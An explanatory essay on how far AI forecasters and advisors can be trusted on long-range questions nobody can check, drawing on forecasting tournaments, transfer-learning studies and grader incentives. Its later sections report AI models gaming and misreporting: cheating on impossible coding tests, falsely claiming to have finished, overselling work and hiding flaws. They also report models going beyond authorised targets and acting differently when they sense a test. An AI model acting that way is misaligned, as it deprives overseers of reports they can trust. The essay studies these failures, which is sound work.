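Some of what makes AI systems good at short questions may also matter less for long ones. De Neufville thinks their main advantage is doing in half an hour research that would take a person a week. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another, on the Pope's travels. Such research is very useful when a document that nobody else has read already contains part of the answer. No such document exists for the river in 2045, though an advisor could still read every past water treaty,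 which few ministries have time to do.

Market prices also help forecasters. ForecastBench shows them the current price on its market questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates how much this helps. Without the price, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on the index, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it. Of the 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market.

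The top entry, from Cassi AI, may have improved on the market price, and so may the superforecasters, who also saw prices. But in about half of the market questions, the price was already within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, so the crowd was already nearly certain of the answers before any AI system began. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI forecaster matched the market and cited market trackers as a main basis for its forecasts. The minister's advisor would have no well-informed market price for each of the three negotiating strategies.

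Most contest questions are also about what will happen, whereas a strategist needs to know what would happen under each option. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that about a year earlier FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic election win would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at FRI expected the systems to improve gradually at conditional questions, and thought they were still worse at them than top superforecasters.

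Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a strategist. Countries that demand a fixed volume of water may end up in more conflicts because they are already on bad terms with their neighbours. The forecast "if we demand a fixed volume, conflict is likely" could then be accurate even though the demand itself doesn't cause conflict. To study whether AI systems can tell cause from correlation, FRI is using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows. If an AI system fails at this in Freeciv, the minister has a strong reason to doubt its advice on (b), but success is only modest encouragement because the game's rules are fixed and known.

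### A tournament about the year 2100

Long-range questions were a problem for the forecasting field before AI systems became good at forecasting. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for such questions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extending methods based on track records to long horizons as an open problem.

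The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI held from June to October 2022, is the closest anyone has come to testing the extrapolation directly. Its 169 participants, some superforecasters and others experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, forecast 172 questions. Some questions resolved within about three years, while others concerned threats to humanity as late as 2100. FRI wanted to know, among other things, whether people who were accurate about the near future would tend to give higher or lower estimates of long-term risks than other participants. If they did, everyone else would have a reason to adjust their own estimates in that direction.

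The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion moved neither side much, despite incentives to share their best arguments. In a Forecasting Research Institute project with 22 forecasters and experts, one group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the other, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Forecasters with excellent records may therefore be wrong on this question by a factor of more than a hundred.

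By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compared participants' accuracy on these with their views on long-run risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The forecasts of the most accurate quarter of participants did not clearly favor one view of 2100 over another.

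Some of the short-run forecasts were far off, especially those about AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
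| AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% received Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, both worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have received. One such miss proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times. Four misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to chance, but they are not independent, because anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI progress would probably have got all four wrong.

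Forecasters have continued to miss. Alexander writes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026).

Subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, so these results don't show that the minister should listen to experts and ignore generalists with good scores. The experts did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

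More worrying for the minister, individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. As suggested earlier, an advisor might score well on such questions by relying on rules of thumb that hold for a few months or years but not for twenty years. Before crediting the advisor with understanding the region, the minister should check that its record beats a forecast of no change.

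### What does a correlation near zero mean?

The tournament does not prove that short-run skill is useless in the long run, partly because 38 questions measure skill badly. Luck blurs the difference between good and bad forecasters, which weakens any correlation with their scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true correlation between skill and a belief about 2100 is 0.3, but four fifths of the variation in scores is luck. The correlation in the data would then be about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation below about 0.15 is hard to tell from chance, so FRI would probably have missed it.

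The participants were also too uniformly good for the tournament to show much about the value of forecasting skill. The most accurate group was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate. Members of the public who answered the same questions were 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, a gap about ten times as large.

The most important limitation is that FRI could only compare accuracy with beliefs about 2100, because nobody knows yet which beliefs are right. Skill could carry over perfectly to long-run questions without producing any correlation between accuracy and beliefs. Suppose the right estimate of some risk is 3%, the good forecasters all say between 2% and 4%, and the bad ones are split between almost nothing and 20%. The good forecasters would be far more accurate, but on average they might be neither more nor less worried than everyone else. The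 correlation would also be zero if all 169 people were equally bad at forecasting 2100.

So the minister can learn almost nothing from the tournament about whether a given advisor's skill extends to forecasts about 2045. When two advisors disagree about the far future, the minister also can't yet point to a finding that people with better short-run scores tend to take one side. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, which will allow a test over eight years instead of three.

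These forecasts would be awkward to score even in 2100. If no catastrophe has happened by then, a person who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and a person who said 10% gets 0.01. Both scores are excellent, and a single event can't show which probability was better. If a catastrophe has happened, there may be nobody left to score them.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) point out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the most important questions may take decades to resolve, while those that resolve quickly may not matter much. They mainly suggest pairing each long-run question with a prediction of what a separate team of top forecasters will say, which can be scored within days. They call this "Reciprocal Scoring" and recommend treating it cautiously, as an imperfect stand-in for the truth.

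There is good reason to be wary of scoring forecasters on how well they predict another team's forecasts. This method rewards careful thought when the other team is also thinking carefully, but it can't expose a mistake that all the best forecasters share. In 2022, a superforecaster who predicted that other superforecasters would give about a 2% chance to an AI winning olympiad gold would have scored very well, even though that forecast was mistaken. AI systems might share even more mistakes than people do, since many forecasting companies build on the same few models.

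Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also doubt that anyone needs to see very far ahead. They expect the most useful people to be those who keep revising short-range forecasts in time for others to act on them, rather than those with a vision of the distant future. That would favour the minister's third strategy, a short interim deal followed by more bargaining, because it leaves much more room to act on new forecasts than a treaty that fixes everyone's share until 2045.

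### Alexander's treaty question

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), Scott Alexander described testing two AI forecasters, from the companies FutureSearch and Preseen. He began with a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, asking how likely colds were to be half as common by 2040. FutureSearch's system took five minutes, cited 212 sources and gave a probability of 7%. Preseen's gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how one read the question. Alexander was pleased that the three forecasts agreed.

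Alexander then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave the treaty a 1% chance, and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. His movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into getting such a treaty. He admits to an "uh oh" moment, but he didn't give up hope, because he decided that the question was outside the range of what AI forecasters are probably good at.

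Alexander has a reasonable case for this limit. Nobody has tested AI forecasters on many unprecedented treaties, so the question is plausibly an example of what Lange calls domain mismatch. Alexander also points out that AI experts have beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI, and the tournament results support this. On the four AI outcomes, experts gave what happened an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters gave it 9.7%. He applies the limit to other subjects too. In the same essay, he doubts that AI forecasters would beat the smart people one trusts at predicting the effects of mass immigration over several decades.

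But the experts' advantage was in predicting what AI systems would be able to do. Whether two governments will sign an agreement is a political question, the kind that superforecasters and competing AI systems usually forecast. The known errors in forecasts of AI progress also don't show whether the treaty forecasts are likely to be too high or too low. Faster progress than expected might frighten both governments into a deal, or convince each that slowing down is too risky.

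The cold forecast makes the case weaker still. It was about whether a new kind of project would succeed fourteen years later, which is well outside the tested range. Alexander said that ideally one would wait until 2040 to see if it was true, but he didn't set it aside. He admits that his rejection of the treaty forecasts is "a bad look".

Doubt about the tested range would justify a discount, but not throwing the forecasts away. Suppose that without them Alexander would have given the treaty a 10% chance, and that he thinks it 78% likely that the systems' skill extends to such questions, the figure the minister reached earlier. (Both numbers are only for illustration.) Taking 1.6% as the average of the two forecasts, he should then believe 0.78 × 1.6% + 0.22 × 10%, or about 3.4%. If he thought it an even bet whether their skill extends that far, he should believe 5.8%. To stay close to 10%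 he would have to be nearly certain that the forecasts were worthless. (Their agreement adds less than it seems to, since both systems may have read much the same news.)

The limit is real, but Alexander's use of it was probably at least partly motivated reasoning. If both systems had answered 40%, the treaty would have been just as unprecedented and the systems just as untested on it. He would have had the same reason to ignore them, but it is hard to believe that he would have.

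## Does an AI model's skill carry over to tasks nobody can check?

Whether Alexander's treaty question was really beyond the AI forecasters' abilities depends on how far a model's skill extends past the tasks its developer trained and tested it on. We will assume for now that the minister's advisor is honestly doing its best, so only its competence is in doubt.

In machine learning, transfer learning means using what a system learned on one task to do another. Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long warned that trust in untestable answers depends on this transfer.

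If somebody could check any given answer, trusting the advisor doesn't require assuming that its skill carries over to uncheckable questions. The minister's staff can't review every short-range forecast, but they can check fifty picked at random. Any forecast might be picked, so the fifty are a fair sample of the rest. Question (a), whether the neighbouring government will fall by June, is one of these forecasts.

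When nobody can test the answers that matter but people can test similar ones, trust in a system depends on its skill carrying over from the testable answers to the others. For example, a system might predict what a person would conclude after ten weeks of thought, when people can test its predictions for two weeks at most. Much of (b), the choice between three treaty strategies, is like this. If the skill didn't carry over, the minister couldn't tell.

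Sometimes the tasks we can check don't even resemble the ones we can't. A system could pass every available test by perfectly predicting what people will choose, without having learned what would be good for them. Question (c), about hardship now for the sake of later generations, may be such a case.

### The case for broad training

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, expects a lot of skill to carry over. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he explained why by comparing today's training with the early history of language models. GPT-1, trained on a small and narrow collection of text, mostly fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, but GPT-2 did after training on a broad sample of the internet. Amodei recalled giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern,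 in effect doing a statistical regression, though it had never seen that exact problem.

He thinks the same thing is now happening with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Developers began with mathematics competitions, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. As with GPT-2, they want general ability to emerge from the variety, so that they don't have to teach every skill separately.

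Patel objected that Amodei's emphasis on verification suggested a lack of faith in generalisation, since people get better at things whether or not anyone can verify the results. Amodei replied that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. But he also said his one fundamental uncertainty was about tasks such as planning a Mars mission, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he said, AI will do all the verifiable tasks and many of the others, but not all.

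*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, mostly agrees with Amodei but adds that models often work well outside their training range, "albeit less well". How much less matters a great deal to the minister, but Amodei gave no figure, and his house-price example is a task that anyone can check.

Anthropic is not relying only on transfer from checkable tasks. Its job advertisement *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* offers experts in philosophy, law, economics and policy $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of work, which includes building tests and training tasks for questions that "have no single checkable answer". This is only weak evidence against Amodei's view, since a company might pay for such work to improve transfer that was already good.

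### How models do when only experts can judge

Some tasks are hard but possible to score, because experts can give a considered opinion on them. These tasks are the closest thing to a test of the minister's problem.

The AI evaluation organisation METR measures a model by its "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the chart with much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement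 than at coding.

One of the judgement tasks was to design a new evaluation for AI systems. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful. Yet the staff also rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". These two statements are hard to reconcile, but the best designs are probably now close to being useful, which is progress but still far behind what the same models can do with code. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

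In *TASTE*, Anthropic researchers Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a similar weakness. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals from 1 to 5. From these scores they drew 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and mostly agreed on which was better. They estimated that another human researcher would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time.

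Random guessing would agree with the experts 50% of the time on average, but with only 92 pairs, it would reach 60% or more about 4% of the time. So Fable 5 probably has some judgement of this kind, but not much. However, the benchmark measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, so a model with better taste than theirs would also lose points.

Work inside AI companies also seems to show a gap. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier and more verifiable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at an 80% success rate, the time horizons projected from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the projections involve converting scores from a different index.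 Real work also differs from benchmarks in many ways besides being harder to check, such as having messy instructions and missing background, so a failure of transfer probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

None of these results isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks. METR and Baig and colleagues measured finished models, whose developers may have trained them directly on design work or on judging research. If Opus 5.5 improved because of such practice, the minister can infer little from its progress about subjects where no practice was available. A cleaner experiment would take two copies of one model, give one much more practice at mathematics and code, and have experts compare their advice on open-ended questions without knowing which copy wrote which.

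AI progress may also be uneven. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research organisation Epoch AI found a recent speed-up on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers have run controlled experiments on a smaller jump, from easy questions to hard ones within a single subject. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, began by measuring difficulty. They collected the answers of thousands of language models to six well-known sets of questions, covering school science, mathematics, reasoning puzzles and exam subjects. They then fitted a formula from educational testing, the Rasch model, which gives each test-taker an ability θ (theta) and each question a difficulty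 β (beta):

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. If its ability is 2 points higher, the chance rises to 88%.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each set into ten equal groups, from easiest to hardest. They trained a model on one group, tested it on the other nine and compared the results with its scores before the extra training. They did this for every group and for seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

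Training helped most on groups of questions about as hard as the ones used in training. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and sometimes the model did worse than before training. On MMLU-Pro, an exam in many subjects, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the neighbouring groups, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. Training on hard questions also transferred poorly to easy ones. On BBH, a set of reasoning puzzles, training on the hardest questions made models worse at the easy ones. The results also varied by model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the benefit transferred moderately well for the Qwen models and hardly at all for the Llama models.

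They also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or answer length, mostly had little to do with how hard the questions were for the models. So if the minister's staff put together "slightly harder" questions to see whether the advisor's skill extends a little further, those questions might be much harder for the advisor or no harder at all.

Other studies have been more encouraging. Kordi and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2024), who found that models trained on easy data did nearly as well on hard questions as models trained on hard data. Kordi and colleagues think such results arose because the studies used human ratings to sort questions into only two or three levels of difficulty, so the "hard" group included many questions that were easy for the models.

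This is good evidence that transfer can't be taken for granted, but it doesn't refute Amodei. He says narrow training fails to generalise, as with GPT-1, and training a small model on one tenth of one set of questions is about as narrow as training gets. Kordi and colleagues didn't test whether a much larger model, trained on thousands of kinds of task, would do better. However, even their hardest questions had definite answers and shared the subject and format of the easy ones. The jump from questions about next month's grain prices to questions about a river treaty in 2045 is surely bigger.

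### What the usual tests leave out

One way to train a model for questions that are too hard for people to answer is to train it on easy questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalisation. Another method, unsupervised elicitation, uses no known answers. Developers look for patterns in what the model already represents, such as an internal signal that separates statements from their opposites, and hope that this signal corresponds to truth.

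Both methods had done well in earlier tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that those tests were too easy. They built harder datasets by removing three properties that had made the earlier tests easier, and no method did reliably well on any of the three challenges.

In the convenient datasets, truth is the most obvious difference between right and wrong answers. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding stray punctuation made less difference, and changing the tense of a solution made very little. They also tested the methods on public statements that differed in both accuracy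 and political leaning. When the prompt asked which statements were factually correct, almost every method's labels matched political leaning better than accuracy.

The usual datasets also contain a balanced mix of good and bad examples, but real data is often lopsided. Most computer commands, for instance, are harmless. Canavan and colleagues tested how well each method distinguished malicious sequences of commands from safe ones. The score was the chance of ranking a random malicious sequence as worse than a random safe one, so guessing earns 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75, with one exception.

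The exception is the most encouraging result in the study. An easy-to-hard method trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger scored 0.87 on a very different task, spotting malicious commands. It reached that score with a 70-billion-parameter model, but scored only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model.

Every question in the usual datasets has an answer the model could give. Canavan and colleagues instead mixed mathematics problems with political value claims, which have no agreed answer. A good method would give high confidence scores on the mathematics and noncommittal ones on the politics. Some methods were good at ranking right solutions above wrong ones, scoring over 0.8, but all of them gave about as much confidence to the political claims as to the mathematics.

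All three difficulties could arise in the treaty case. The advisor might notice which strategy the minister prefers more easily than it notices the merits of the three. Most past cases might be treaties that survived, leaving few disasters to learn from. Question (c) may have no agreed answer. The confidence result also weakens the case for the method of Garg and colleagues described earlier, which predicts a system's accuracy in a new domain from its confidence there.

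These were small open models answering without written reasoning, and a few of the datasets were artificial, as Canavan and colleagues admit. A 2026 advisor that can think at length might do much better. Still, the experimenters could detect the failures only because they had the right answers, which the minister would not have.

### True tasks and proxy tasks

Better training methods might overcome each of these problems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, identify a difficulty that would remain. They work at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and are concerned with plans to have AI systems do safety research. They assume, as here, that the systems are not sabotaging anything. Their argument uses a distinction between a true task, which is the one people want done, and a proxy task, a checkable one that stands in for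 it:

1. Suppose the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether an AI model is honest. Nobody can reliably score attempts at it.
2. Developers therefore train on a proxy that they can score, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests.
3. Some transfer is plausible. The tasks look similar, and a system that predicts the results well may have learned what drives a model's behaviour.
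4. But the proxy contains information only about how models behave in those tests. If the tests measure honesty badly, a system can become excellent at predicting them without learning to design a better one.
5. To find out whether the skill transferred, somebody would have to score the true task, and step 1 ruled that out.

In the treaty case, short-range forecasting is the proxy and choosing a strategy is the true task.

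In coding, people can score both whether code works and whether it is good enough to use. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), AI agents attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. They often wrote code that worked but that nobody could easily use as it stood, because of poor testing, formatting or general quality. A benchmark that ran only automatic checks would have counted that code as a success. METR could discover the gap only because experienced programmers can tell usable code from unusable code. The sample was small, and coding agents have improved greatly since early 2025.

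Bowkis and colleagues recognise that researchers could solve this problem by understanding generalisation well enough to predict when a proxy will work, or by getting better at judging the true task. Either would take much more research.

### Why the remaining errors are the ones people miss

Experts could grade the advisor's strategic memos directly instead of relying on a proxy. Bowkis and colleagues think direct grading works for some tasks that lack clear criteria, such as writing, because people are good judges of prose. They give the same reason in reply to Amodei, arguing that a model that writes well needn't have transferred any skill from mathematics, since developers can train it on writing with human feedback.

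Tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed are the problem, because reviewers share the same mistakes and adding more reviewers helps much less. If their mistakes were random, a second and third reviewer would catch most of what the first one missed.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a batch of memos contains 100 obvious errors and 100 subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The developer then trains the advisor on the reviewers' verdicts until it makes only a tenth as many obvious errors. This training rarely penalizes subtle errors, so suppose their number stays the same.

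| | Errors in the memos | Errors reviewers catch | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: obvious | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Before training: subtle | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| After training: obvious | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| After training: subtle | 100 | 10 | 90 |

Reviewers used to catch 100 errors and now catch 19, so the advisor appears to have improved about fivefold. But the number they miss has only fallen from 100 to 91, and nearly all of those are subtle. Training could also increase the number of subtle errors if some of them make a memo more persuasive.

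An AI system may also make mistakes that people haven't learned to look for. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a test for scheming and might name the file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

Combining good pieces of work can go wrong too. Suppose the advisor supports its chosen strategy with ten studies, each with a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 6 in a million. If all ten rest on the same assumption about the neighbour's intentions, and are wrong only if that assumption is, the chance is 30%. A shared assumption is more likely when one model writes all ten studies.

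Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument, not a measurement, and its strength depends on how flawed human judgement is in a given field. They accept that human research also contains errors. For decades, physicists believed in the aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light. They eventually abandoned it after more experiments and a better theory, but the minister has only one treaty and must wait twenty years for the result.

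### What kind of feedback teaches judgement?

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career studying experts' errors, while his colleague in the field Gary Klein had studied the skill of people such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The environment must be regular, so that current signs are reliably connected to later events, and the expert must have had plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet these conditions far better than stock pickers or long-range political forecasters.

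A language model meets the second condition in an unusual way. In early training, it predicts the next piece of a text and gets immediate, unambiguous feedback, trillions of times. But this feedback shows only whether the model predicted what somebody wrote. If a diplomat's memo recommended fixed water volumes, that recommendation is the correct prediction, even if the policy later failed.

A model that learns to predict what people wrote should pick up some real skill if those people had good feedback. For example, a model trained on thousands of annotated chess games has learned from people who quickly found out when they were wrong. People who wrote about long-run strategy mostly didn't find out, so a model can learn to sound like an experienced strategist without learning much that works.

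Some of the texts a model learns from include outcomes. A history of an old treaty usually reports how it ended, and a model that learns to predict the ending gets a kind of feedback on strategy. A model can train on accounts of hundreds of long treaties, while a diplomat might see only a handful through in a career. But the histories omit what would have happened under strategies that nobody chose, and historians choose which facts to mention when they know the result.

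In later training, both conditions hold about as well as they ever do for code and mathematics. When people rate the model's advice, the feedback is quick, but the model learns what people approve of, which may not be good advice.

An AI advisor can't make up for an irregular environment by reading more. If a river basin's security over twenty years depends mostly on coups, droughts and technologies that nobody could have foreseen, even an advisor with perfect feedback on every past treaty would do only modestly better than chance. It might still do better than the ministry's staff, by picking up weak patterns that no person has seen enough cases to notice.

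Kahneman and Klein wrote about intuition, but an advisor can also reason in explicit steps that a hydrologist can follow. The minister has more reason to rely on those steps than on the advisor's unexplained sense of which strategy is safest.

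## Does an AI try as hard and report as honestly where nobody can check?

An advisor's explicit reasoning helps the minister only if the advisor did the work it describes and mentions the weak points. So far we have assumed that it does both. But an advisor could give careless or flattering advice because its training rewarded it, even if the advisor has no secret plan, which is a separate worry we discuss later.

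### How training can reward looking good

When the people or AI models grading a model's answers can't tell good work from work that only looks good, training teaches the model to produce work that looks good. This is why, as Bowkis and colleagues argued, the errors left in AI research would be the ones reviewers miss. Training with such graders also affects whether a model admits its errors.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the advisor is writing a practice memo during training and its analysis has a serious gap. A grader gives the memo 6 points if the advisor admits the gap, 8 if the advisor hides it and the grader doesn't notice, and 2 if the grader finds it. If c is the grader's chance of finding a hidden gap, hiding it earns on average:

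8 × (1 − c) + 2 × c = 8 − 6c

Hiding the gap earns more on average than the 6 points for admitting it whenever c, the chance that the grader finds it, is below one third. For a piece of code, automatic tests might find the gap 90% of the time, so hiding it would earn an average of 2.6 points and training would favour admitting it. For a memo on a river treaty in 2045, the grader might find the gap only 10% of the time, so hiding it would earn an average of 7.4 points and training would favour that instead. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone.

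Effort works in much the same way. If a grader can't tell a thorough memo from a hasty one, both get the same score, so even a small penalty for taking too long favours the hasty one.

Models sometimes reason about how a grader will judge their work. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, this happened in most of the longer coding episodes at the start of reinforcement learning. Anthropic counted only episodes in which the instructions hadn't mentioned a grader. It doesn't think most of this reasoning led to cheating.

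### Greenblatt's complaint

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, describes what such training may have produced in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He used two Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, on large, difficult projects, often leaving them to work alone for a long time. He found that they oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. These faults were worst on tasks that were hard to check.

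In one case Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran so that a user could interrupt it partway through. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because nothing they tested had changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked outright whether it had made the change, it said it hadn't.

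Another time, a model wrote a set of multi-step questions that accidentally gave away the answer to a middle step. It showed Greenblatt a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw. He says he almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done a poor job.

The minister could have a second AI system review the first one's work to catch such things. This helped when Greenblatt tried it, but the first model's write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that the model had achieved something it hadn't, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. On conceptual and writing tasks, where no program can grade the result, the models hardly seemed to try. He suspects that this apparent lack of effort has partly separate causes.

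Greenblatt calls the general pattern "apparent-success-seeking". He thinks it comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training rather than from a hidden goal. He had not seen an Anthropic model tell a direct and obviously intentional lie. That description is slightly generous, because he also reports that a model would sometimes declare an unfinished checklist complete so that it would be allowed to stop.

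This evidence comes mainly from one researcher's experience with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt says his way of working makes the faults more common and more visible, and he expects far fewer of them in ordinary programming under close supervision. He often couldn't tell whether a model was hiding a problem or had failed to notice it. Some people told him that OpenAI's coding system, Codex, oversold its work less but was also less competent at loosely specified tasks.

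In April 2026 he thought it about 70% likely that these faults would be much reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about 45% likely that they would be virtually gone. Those forecasts were for tasks like his own. He thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't check the result, and judging an answer may be almost as hard as producing one. Question (b), the choice between three treaty strategies, has all of these features.

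### What developers have measured

Developers can measure cheating by setting a task that nobody can complete, so the honest response is to report failure. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task 29% of the time.

Newer models do better on several measures of this kind. *Section 4a*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often that model cheated on impossible coding problems. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an article for software engineers, cites a later Anthropic card on how often models wrote dishonest summaries of code. Anthropic's September card covers what happened during training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released the same month, reports how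 often OpenAI's models went beyond the target they were allowed to work on when a task was difficult or impossible.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on impossible coding problems | Opus 4.6: 45% | Mythos Preview: 37.5% |
| The same, after an instruction not to cheat | Opus 4.6: 37.5% | Mythos Preview: 20% |
| Dishonest summaries of code | Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | Fable 5: 4.6% |
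| Final reports in training that contradicted what the model did | Opus 4.6: 0.59% | Mythos 5.1: 0.18% |
| Going beyond the authorised target | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

Every row in the table shows an improvement, and some are very large. Greenblatt's forecast that the more measurable faults would shrink looks right so far. The rows measure different things, so a drop from 45% in one row to 0.18% in a lower one would not be evidence of improvement.

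The 0.18% rate of false reports may be an undercount, because Anthropic built the measure to flag only clear-cut cases. It is also an average over a large number of training tasks, so the rate could be much higher on hard ones. If all the false reports came from the hardest 1% of tasks, the rate on those would be 18%. Attempts at cheating were much more common than false reports. On one group of training tasks, Anthropic flagged attempts to get hold of answers or hidden tests in roughly 20% of Mythos 5.1's episodes, although the attempts rarely earned a reward.

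The impossible tasks are probably the closest match to (b). An honest advisor might have to tell the minister that the evidence doesn't settle which strategy is safest in 2045. That answer is unwelcome, like admitting that a program can't pass its tests, and a confident recommendation would look more like a finished job. Researchers can recognise a fake solution to an impossible coding task because they know no real one exists, but the minister doesn't know whether the strategic question has a good answer.

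None of these figures can measure honesty on uncheckable questions, because each one required someone to establish what the model had done. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that seeing no failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

Models may also behave differently when they think somebody is testing them. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post from November 2026, cheema examines Anthropic's figures for its newer model, Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, signals inside the model suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had affected one of its choices. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

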